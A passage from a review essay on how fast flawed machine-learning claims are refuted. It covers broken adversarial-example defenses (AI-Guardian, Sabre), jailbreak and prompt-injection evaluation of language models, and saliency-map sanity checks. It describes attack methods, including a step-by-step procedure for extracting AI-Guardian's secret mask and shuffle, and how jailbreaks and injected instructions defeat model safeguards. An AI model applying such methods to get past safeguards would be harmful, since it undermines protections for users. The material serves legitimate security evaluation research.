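1. **Find the covered pixels.** Send the server a blank image, then copies that each have one pixel changed. If the scores stay exactly the same, the pattern covers that pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
2. **Find the shuffle.** Take ten gradient steps on the network to turn each class into each other class. Training has made the shuffled label the easiest wrong answer to reach. This step needs no queries.
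3. **Find the pattern.** Guess a pattern, and adjust it until the network's scores on covered images match the server's. The answers from the first step provide enough data.

Each step worked perfectly on 100 test models. Once the attacker knows the secrets, an ordinary gradient attack is enough. On the developers' own model, with a budget of 0.25, this attack produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time and lowered accuracy to 0%. Carlini summarizes the result as a fall in robustness from 98% to 8%. The 8% seems to be the share of images on which the targeted attack failed. The developers acknowledged that the attack worked.

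Reviewers could have spotted the problem from the graphs. Zhu and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded at most about 30% of the time at a budget of 2, twice what an attacker needs to replace any image with any other. The success rate was below 15% when the attacker could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains nearly all of a handwritten digit.

Tramèr told Carlini about the paper, and the language model GPT-4 wrote all the code for the attack on Carlini's instructions. The record of this work is dated 7 June 2023. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* appeared 43 days later, so this interval made up most of the two months. During it, AI-Guardian's developers supplied their code and commented on a draft. Carlini believed that writing the attack by hand would have been faster.

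### Sabre

The following year, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted another defense with impossible results. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a filter that cleans the input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The paper claimed to cut attack success on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

One graph showed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, far above the grey-image limit of 10%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives a figure of about 92.66% for the same budget, which GPT-4 had estimated from a screenshot. On a dataset of spoken commands, Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one, scoring 83.57% on unaltered recordings, 91.21% after a single gradient step and 95.68% after 20 steps of PGD.

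Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters noisy inputs more strongly, and that the unaltered recordings had contained noise too. Carlini pointed out that if that were the reason, an attacker who changed nothing would do better than the attacks in the paper. Diallo and Patras accepted the grey-image limit in theory but argued that an attack might not find such a change. That argument defends their experiment but doesn't support a claim about robust accuracy.

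The Sabre team's comparison was also faulty. They reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, when the usual figure is around 90%. They attributed the gap to training with a seven-step attack instead of a 40-step one. Whatever the cause, the low baseline made Sabre's improvement look much larger than it was.

Carlini traced the impossible results to one line of the evaluation code. That line replaced the useful gradient of Sabre's filter with the stand-in that treats the filter as if it did nothing. Athalye and colleagues had devised this stand-in to strengthen attacks, but here it weakened them by discarding the more informative gradient. With the line removed, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5% after the original seven attack steps and to 0% after 100.

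Diallo and Patras acknowledged this break and released a changed version, which Carlini also broke. The same thing happened twice more:

| Version | Change to the defense | Carlini's one-line edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Remove the stand-in gradient | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Round the colour values | Add a stand-in gradient | 0% on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
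| Third, 24–27 May | Round to eight levels inside the filter | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth, 4 June | Remove the rounding | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

Sabre's second version included a special rounding function that was supposed to have a usable gradient. Rounding a larger number should never give a smaller result, but the function's gradient was negative almost everywhere, so an attacker who followed it moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini called this the most extreme case of a misleading gradient he had seen. The 79% accuracy that remained on MNIST came from turning every pixel black or white. That technique alone had left 87% accuracy in 2017, so Sabre had apparently made it less effective.

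#### Nine weeks without the code

Carlini sent Diallo and Patras the second attack in late March 2024. They answered that the new version was still incomplete for CIFAR-10, but did not describe the missing change or provide code for it. They had not given him a trained CIFAR-10 model either, and he had tested the attack on one he had trained with their code. He wrote to them six times in six weeks and then asked the conference's program chairs for help, without result. He published his criticism on 6 May, two weeks before the conference.

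The developers released corrections and a trained model on 24 and 27 May, just after the conference had ended. It had taken Carlini about nine weeks to get the complete release, and he broke this version on 27 May, the same day he received it.

Diallo and Patras had said several times that rounding was a necessary part of the original defense, which they had left out of the first release by accident. With the fourth version, they said instead that the code without rounding matched the original experiments. Carlini ran their own PGD test on this version and got 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the paper reported 93%. By his account, they were unwilling to check the adversarial examples he sent them for it.

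Arguably, the code kept changing while Carlini attacked it, and none of these programs was the defense in the paper. If so, nobody outside the original team can establish how robust the original system was. The published figures would still be wrong, because the 60% claim is impossible for any program.

### A faulty break

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that examines an image at several noisy resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. The paper reported about 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. On 22 November 2024, 106 days after the preprint, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) presented an attack that seemed to reduce that accuracy almost to zero.

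Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds and correctly limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change came to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. The altered images were visibly noisy.

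Fort found the error by trying to reproduce the attack while strictly tracking the perturbation, then reading the attackers' code. The first author agreed on 10 December, 18 days after publication, and Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later. A corrected attack still reduced accuracy to 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10.

Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the defense than the quick demonstration the critics had attacked. He called this preliminary. Both results may be right for their own models, and Fort concedes that the defense is somewhat vulnerable to attacks within the budget.

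He also questioned whether all the remaining attack successes were model errors. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images, a house that the model labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Most people chose the model's label. This is weak evidence because there were only two images and the audience chose from a short list of answers, but it raises the same doubt about 8/255 as the tests with people by Bartoldson and colleagues.

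The attack success rate helped correct errors by the critics as well as the developers. Both sides had agreed on the budget, so Fort could compare pairs of images and show that the attack exceeded it, though he needed the attackers' code to find out why.

### Break, concession and corrected record

The time a correction takes can be measured to one of three events: someone publicly breaks the defense, the developers concede that the claim was wrong, or someone corrects or withdraws the published paper. The public break usually comes first.

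Developers have often conceded quickly. In the 2020 study, the developers of twelve defenses saw the attacks in advance and confirmed them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged the attack on AI-Guardian before it was published. Other developers have narrowed their claims after their defenses were broken, as Ma and colleagues did in 2018. Diallo and Patras told Carlini that they had intended Sabre to resist only the attacks in their paper, although the paper described it as robust to adaptive attacks. They used "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each input.

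Corrections to the published record seem to be rare. In an August 2020 talk, Tramèr reportedly counted about 40 publicly broken defenses and found that their developers had withdrawn one paper and amended another. The count is hard to check because USENIX, the computing association that hosted the talk, records only its title and date, and there seems to be no published list of the papers.

Uncorrected papers can mislead later researchers. Diallo and Patras compared Sabre with ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues had broken four years earlier. Diallo and Patras knew about the break but did not mention it in their paper or try the attack that had worked on ME-Net. They told Carlini they had used ME-Net because it was a similar method with high reported robustness.

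### Claims that nobody attacked

There appears to be no systematic study of how long defenses survive. The lags in the table cannot replace one, because such a table includes only defenses that someone has broken.

Suppose researchers publish 100 defenses on the same day, and critics attack 20 of them and break all 20 within three months. The average lag among the broken defenses is at most three months. The other 80 have not been broken yet, so the median lag for all 100 could be ten years, or infinite if most are never broken. A proper estimate would have to include the unbroken defenses, how long each had survived, and whether anyone had seriously tested it. Recent cases also bias the average toward short lags, because any break published so far of a defense from January 2026 must have a lag of less than a year.

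Many defenses have probably never been tested. The abstract of a 2019 keynote by Carlini mentions several hundred defense papers. If that means at least 300, the roughly 40 breaks known in 2020 covered at most about one in eight. In 2023 Carlini wrote that hundreds of new defenses appeared every year, and when he and his colleagues searched for papers to build AutoAdvExBench, they found 1,652 that might propose a defense.

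We can't infer from these cases that defenses without a published break would fail just as fast, because critics don't pick defenses at random. Carlini, for example, chose AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure". Some of the defenses without a published break have also been tested, since RobustBench runs AutoAttack on the models it lists.

Quick corrections also did little to stop the same mistake from recurring. Misleading gradients accounted for most of the failures in 2018, appeared again in 2020, and explain the first three breaks of Sabre in 2024. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described a persistent cycle of defenses and breaks. They added that adversarial training, the main defense that has held up, doesn't transfer between threat models.

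### Dependence on a few attackers

Carlini helped write every attack paper used for the table except the one by Uesato and colleagues. The studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020 and the CVPR note together broke 32 defenses, one of them only partially. If Tramèr's count of about 40 included all of these, Carlini contributed to roughly four-fifths of the known breaks. By May 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones.

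This may exaggerate how scarce the skill is. Carlini supervised four undergraduates with no experience of adversarial attacks. They broke several defenses and published the results at ICLR 2022. In 2024 he estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people could do the same, and was surprised that dozens of them weren't racing to attack papers at the top conferences. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next such defense at a leading security conference before he did.

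Researchers seem more likely to have lacked motivation than ability. Breaking one defense rarely counts as a research contribution, and Carlini writes that people he respects tried to talk him out of criticising Sabre publicly. Without him and a few regular collaborators, several of the lags in the table would probably be much longer, even with the same measure.

The Sabre case led Carlini to remark that critics in most fields can only "complain bitterly", while those in security can break the claim. He could show that the first version of Sabre had 0% accuracy without Diallo and Patras agreeing with him about their method.

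The contrast is somewhat overstated, since researchers in other fields can repeat an experiment or find an error in a proof. But repeating an experiment can be expensive, and a different result leaves room to argue about what the second team did differently. An adversarial example works on the developers' own model, so there is less room for this argument. Carlini lost this advantage when he had no code for the next version of Sabre. He wrote that he could only complain, as people do about bad science in other fields.

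## Language models: the same measure with less agreement on what counts

Researchers also report attack success rates for language models, mostly for two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model will read while working for someone else. Prompt injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent, because agents can send messages or make payments.

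Many of the people who attacked image defenses now work on language models and use the same measure. But the measure alone doesn't make refutation quick. Claims about language models are harder to settle because attackers and defenders often disagree about the threat model, many of the models are closed, and searching for attacks takes a lot of resources.

### What changes

Success is harder to judge for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier, which succeeds if the label is wrong. A jailbreak succeeds if the response is harmful, and Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. People without specialist knowledge may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

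Attacks on language models also have no equivalent of the perturbation budget. Image attacks need one because the altered picture must still show the same thing. Instructions for a crime are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. This freedom is more realistic than a norm bound, but it gives developers and critics more room to disagree about which attacks should count.

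A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero against anyone who can only send it text. An image classifier can't score well this way, because one that always gives the same answer is wrong about most images. Language-model defenses therefore need a second score, for usefulness, which is also hard to define.

Finally, words cannot change in small steps as colour values can, so gradients are a much poorer guide for attacks on text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that one standard gradient-based attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Attacks on images usually need far fewer queries.

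### Judges

Reading thousands of responses takes a long time, so most researchers use an automated judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. The crudest kind counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Other judges are classifiers trained for the task, or general language models given written instructions.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the results with all three types of judge. The table shows the attack success rates for three of the jailbreaks, and for a separate test in which they sent one model each request 100 times without a jailbreak.

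| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged request, 100 tries | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight jailbreaks according to two judges and the least successful according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The classifier gave fictional scenarios a lower success rate than the language model did, but gave translation a higher one, so the judges differ in more than strictness. Part of the gap may come from a separate program that chose which response the classifier would score.

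*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges, a trained classifier and three general language models, with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. Gao's figures imply that the people judged about 45% of the responses harmful, the classifier about 53%, and the language models 36%, 8% and 3%. The language models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a stronger judge would probably come closer to the human verdict.

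Judge errors also remove a useful property of the image measure, which can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. A judge can mistake a harmless response for a harmful one, which makes the reported attack success rate too high. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result for one response per request:

reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

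Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%. On the first system's responses, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. On the second system's responses, it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but the second looks safer because its reported rate is 14 percentage points lower.

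### Attempt limits

For prompt injection, a program can often check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, so researchers may not need a judge. The attack success rate still depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, wrote 21 scenarios with fixed checks, such as whether a reply contains a secret code. They had three commercial models, since superseded, attack and defend in every combination. Each model defended itself in 315 separate contests of up to 15 rounds:

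| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns come from the same saved records and the same checks. After one round, all three models look almost perfectly secure. Jain and colleagues stopped at round 15 to save computation, while the success rate was still rising, so the second column isn't final either.

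If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Results from real attacks can differ greatly from what this formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others, so extra attempts help less and less.

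The attack success rate also depends on what each side remembers. In a smaller test by Jain and colleagues, attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, and attackers who could not see them succeeded in none. In another test, letting the defender remember earlier rounds lowered the rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. Researchers therefore can't calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and have to measure it under stated rules.

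Extra attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, an attack that can make up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Judges did little better than chance at separating harmful responses from harmless ones, but the human labels covered only responses that another judge had already flagged. This leaves out the easy refusals, so the result exaggerates the problem for ordinary use.

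### Comparing rates across papers

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Published comparisons often don't meet the first condition. One paper reported 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, but the 89% was based on 392 responses per request and the 31% on only one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

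Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2, an open model, 50 times with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one attempt appeared to succeed. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical, but some elaborate jailbreaks may work no better than repeating the request.

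The requests can also be faulty. The same earlier study had ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. Most jailbreaks also have adjustable settings, and papers often report results for only the best one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes reporting how far the best setting exceeds the average and how many requests succeed under at least one setting.

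A fixed standard like RobustBench would remove some of these differences. The industry consortium MLCommons has attempted one, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark sends each system 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. Across eight open models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks.

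Three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. This was possible because the benchmark pools the results of all its attacks instead of taking the worst one for each request. A worst-case measure could not produce this result, because an attacker can always send the plain request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that some models may have refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak, or that the judges made mistakes. They found that the judges tended to call safe responses unsafe.

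They also keep the attack prompts secret to stop developers from tuning models to the test and to avoid helping attackers. Approved auditors and researchers can apply for access. These are good reasons, but a critic without access cannot repeat the test, whereas anyone can run AutoAttack.

### Whether evaluation is getting harder

Rando and colleagues argued in early 2025 that adversarial problems had become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The version published at ICML 2026 has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Besides the problems with judges and unbounded attackers, they point out that companies update closed models without notice, so a critic may not be able to reproduce an earlier result. A defense can also look better than it is if it filters responses with a model similar to the judge, since both will miss the same harmful responses.

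Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They answer that dangerous knowledge can be spread over many answers that each look harmless. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

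Their argument is strongest for measuring progress, because researchers can still refute a defense's claims. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues overturned the claims of twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. One of them, Meta SecAlign, had appeared only in July 2025, so its correction lag was about three months, similar to those of the ICLR 2018 defenses.

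The original developers had mostly tested their defenses with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attacks they had not adapted. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade ago. The twelve defenses had no common test, so they followed each one's original evaluation, and they warn that the rates are not comparable between defenses. They also checked the successful attacks by hand. This mattered because a bad judge alone can produce a 90-point gap, as the translation example shows.

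People were still better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded on every case in a selected set, compared with 69% for an automated search. The comparison favours the participants because it pools their efforts. Still, a failed automated attack is weaker evidence of security for a language model than for an adversarially trained image classifier.

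Critics can refute a claim of near-zero attack success by producing many successes that both sides accept, even if nobody agrees on the exact rate. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt attacks that serve as an "existence proof" from their criticism. To decide whether one system is safer than another, however, researchers also need to agree on the requests, the judge and the number of attempts. Image researchers agreed on most of this in their threat models, which made their attack success rates more informative.

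### Defenses that restrict what an agent can do

Some system-level defenses against prompt injection have held up better. They use ordinary program code to restrict the agent's actions and don't rely on recognising malicious text. For instance, the code may allow a payment only to a recipient the user named.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses against an automated attacker that learns only whether its earlier attempts succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a text filter called PIGuard blocked every attack in a fixed set, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Against three system-level defenses, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attack success stayed at or below 11% for every type of task. CaMeL, another system-level defense, was the most effective overall.

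CaMeL reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks more than any other defense on four of the five models. DRIFT reduced it by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven points. The attacker had only six rounds to improve each attack, so an attacker with more rounds might succeed more often. Some of the people who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE.

Narisetty and colleagues, who did not develop Progent, tested it on a small open model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to the defense succeeded 2.6% of the time. This result is weaker support than it seems, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the standard attack. The lower rate suggests that the adapted attack was poor, unless the difference was due to chance. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template and note that stronger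 attacks remain untested.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this approach. It reports that, among nine configurations, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked the model's responses let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Like certified defenses, these defenses get part of their protection from their design. If the code correctly blocks all payments to unknown recipients, no wording can get one through. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, and it doesn't cover harmful text that involves no forbidden action. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) still described the wider problem of prompt injection as far from solved, even though models had nearly perfect scores on some benchmarks.

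## Explanation claims tested with controls and theorems

A critic can refute a robustness claim by finding an altered image that the model gets wrong. But it isn't clear what evidence would refute an explanation claim, such as that a classifier labelled a picture "horse" because of the animal's head.

If the critic paints a grey patch over the head and the model still classifies the picture as a horse, people who trust the explanation can reply that the model used the head in the original picture and used the legs only when the head was missing. If the classification does change, a sceptic can reply that the training data had no horses with patched heads, and that the patch itself caused the change. Neither result is decisive, because nobody knows which parts of the original picture the model used.

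A heat map that "explains" a model's output may show the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, the pixels the model could not do without, or the pixels whose information reached the output. These need not be the same pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score each part of an input, traces many known failures to people using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for.

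Few papers formally define what their explanations should achieve. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explanation papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined the goal. These figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with the team on 22 of 25 spot checks. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

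Some critics have therefore run controls in which they change something that any acceptable explanation should depend on, such as the model's weights, and check whether the explanation changes too. Others have proved theorems about what whole classes of explanation methods cannot do.

### How saliency maps work

Researchers call heat maps for images saliency maps. Several methods produce them from the gradient of a class score S with respect to the image x:

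- **Plain gradient.** The map is ∂S/∂x, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the score. It usually looks noisy.
- **Guided backpropagation.** This method computes the same gradient but replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU unit on the backward pass. The maps are much cleaner and often trace the outline of the object.
- **Integrated gradients.** This method adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline image b, usually solid black, to the real image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images: (x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + a(x − b))/∂x da.
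- **GradCAM.** This method uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by guided backpropagation to add detail.

### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned:

1. Compute the map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
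3. Continue down the network, layer by layer, until all its weights are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with several similarity measures.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about horses, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't show what the trained network learned.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomised. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the digit's shape had led to the answer.

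They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in a picture without using any model. The two looked strikingly similar, so someone who expects a bird's outline to matter would find either picture convincing.

In the integrated gradients maps, the bird in one test image remained recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. But the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost at once when they kept the positive and negative signs of the values. It stayed high only when they ignored the signs.

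### A quick correction about signs

The signed comparison was a response to criticism. Adebayo and colleagues had presented a shorter paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, at an ICLR workshop in spring 2018. It ignored signs when measuring similarity and found that networks with random and learned weights gave similar explanations.

In June, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop integrated gradients, objected to this in *A Note about*. Besides the missing signs, they pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero for any network, and these matching zeros push the correlation towards 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digits by random numbers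 gave 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image.

By October, both sides had reported that the signed correlation drops to zero, but they still differed in emphasis. Adebayo and colleagues stressed that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a genuine one, while Sundararajan and Taly blamed how researchers drew the maps. The numerical part of the dispute took only a few months to resolve because anyone could recompute the correlation.

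### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel had already published a proof explaining why guided backpropagation behaves this way in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (May 2018). They showed that for a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, regardless of which class score it is computed for.

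A simplified case shows the reason. Let a patch of the image be the vector (1, 0), and let the network have four filters:

(0.7, 0.7), (0.7, −0.7), (−0.7, 0.7), (−0.7, −0.7).

A ReLU unit is active only if its filter points roughly the same way as the patch, so only the first two filters are active. The gradient is the sum of these two filters, weighted by the layer above. If both weights are 1, the sum is (1.4, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch. If the weights are 1 and −1, the sum is (0, 1.4), which is perpendicular to the patch.

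Random weights are negative half the time, so the plain gradient of a random network looks like noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms, leaving a sum of filters that all point partly in the direction of the patch. With many filters, their components in other directions cancel, so the sum resembles the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that for filters covering 3 by 3 colour pixels, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

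This theorem holds for random weights. A trained network's filters are not spread evenly in all directions, so its map need not copy the input. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) extended the criticism to many other methods that modify the backward pass and concluded that they do not explain a network's decisions faithfully.

### Disputes over the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some methods had failed the checks because of the images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps would then match even if the method worked properly.

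They designed tasks in which a correct map for a trained network should look different from the map for a random one. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group of classes. The random network's map covered both objects. After training, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso but not the baboon.

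The result contradicts the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but the test was limited. Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and judged the maps by looking at examples. They also didn't conclude that guided backpropagation is trustworthy. They think a carefully designed randomization test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

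Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method could get an excellent score on these checks by ignoring the model and returning fresh random noise each time, because its maps before and after randomization would be completely different. Noisy methods such as the plain gradient therefore have an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

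Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes change little when a network's weights are randomized. Randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and regions that strongly activate the lower layers tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above them. They proved that when one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution under random weights at most about 3% of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the team randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that hardly changed was correct in that case.

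A different measure reversed the ranking. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map rated most important and recorded how far the class score fell. By this measure, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did clearly worse than guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method several of the group had helped develop. They acknowledge that blurring is also imperfect, because it produces unnatural images and the result depends on how one alters them. Both measures are reasonable, and without ground truth researchers cannot tell which ranking is right.

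They accept that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanations, but recommend using the randomization test only for a yes-or-no answer. A method that fails the test can be ruled out for certain purposes, if the randomization changed the model and a correct map would have looked different. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Some defenses have robustness certificates, but saliency maps have no equivalent.

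Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defended the methods that had failed. They proved, under milder assumptions than Nie and colleagues, that methods including guided backpropagation and a common form of LRP approximately recover the input in a random network. Nie and colleagues had taken this as a sign that the maps are unrelated to the network's decisions. The two teams agree on the mathematics, but Zheng and colleagues see the purpose of the maps as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than scoring each pixel, so they expect the maps to change little after randomization.

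Researchers still use the test, often in modified form. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes a 2024 revision that averages over noisy copies of the input. Another revision no longer compares the maps directly. As *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes it, the score is

(complexity of the random model's map − complexity of the trained model's map) / complexity of the trained model's map.

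In October 2026, *GNN-VIEW* applied a version of this test to weather models. It compared the trained model's explanations with those of five randomized copies. It also compared them with the input, which helps detect methods that merely reproduce it.

### Correction lag for saliency maps

*Striving for Simplicity* introduced guided backpropagation in December 2014, about 40 months before the ICLR workshop. By the workshop, Guided GradCAM had been public for about 18 months and integrated gradients for about 13. The seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke before the same ICLR conference lasted 97 days.

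The 40-month lag depends on what counts as the claim and what counts as the refutation. *Striving for Simplicity* presented guided backpropagation as a way to visualize what a network's higher layers had learned, and others later used it to explain individual decisions. Nie and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and 2017 that had noticed its maps barely change when a different class is being explained. Measuring to the first of these papers would shorten the lag to two years or less. Researchers have not yet agreed on a verdict, so if the lag ends only with agreement, it has not ended.

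Randomizing a network's weights takes a few lines of code, and anyone with a trained model could have done it in 2015, so the effort involved doesn't explain the delay. But somebody first had to think of the test and argue that a good explanation should pass it, whereas critics of a defense could start from the accuracy figure in its paper.

### Attention weights

A similar dispute arose over attention, a component of many language-processing models. It gives each word t a weight α_t. The weights add up to 1, and the model bases its answer on the weighted average

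h = Σ α_t · h_t,

where h_t is the model's internal representation of word t. Many papers displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and treated the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the answer.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions for treating attention weights as explanations. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different answers.

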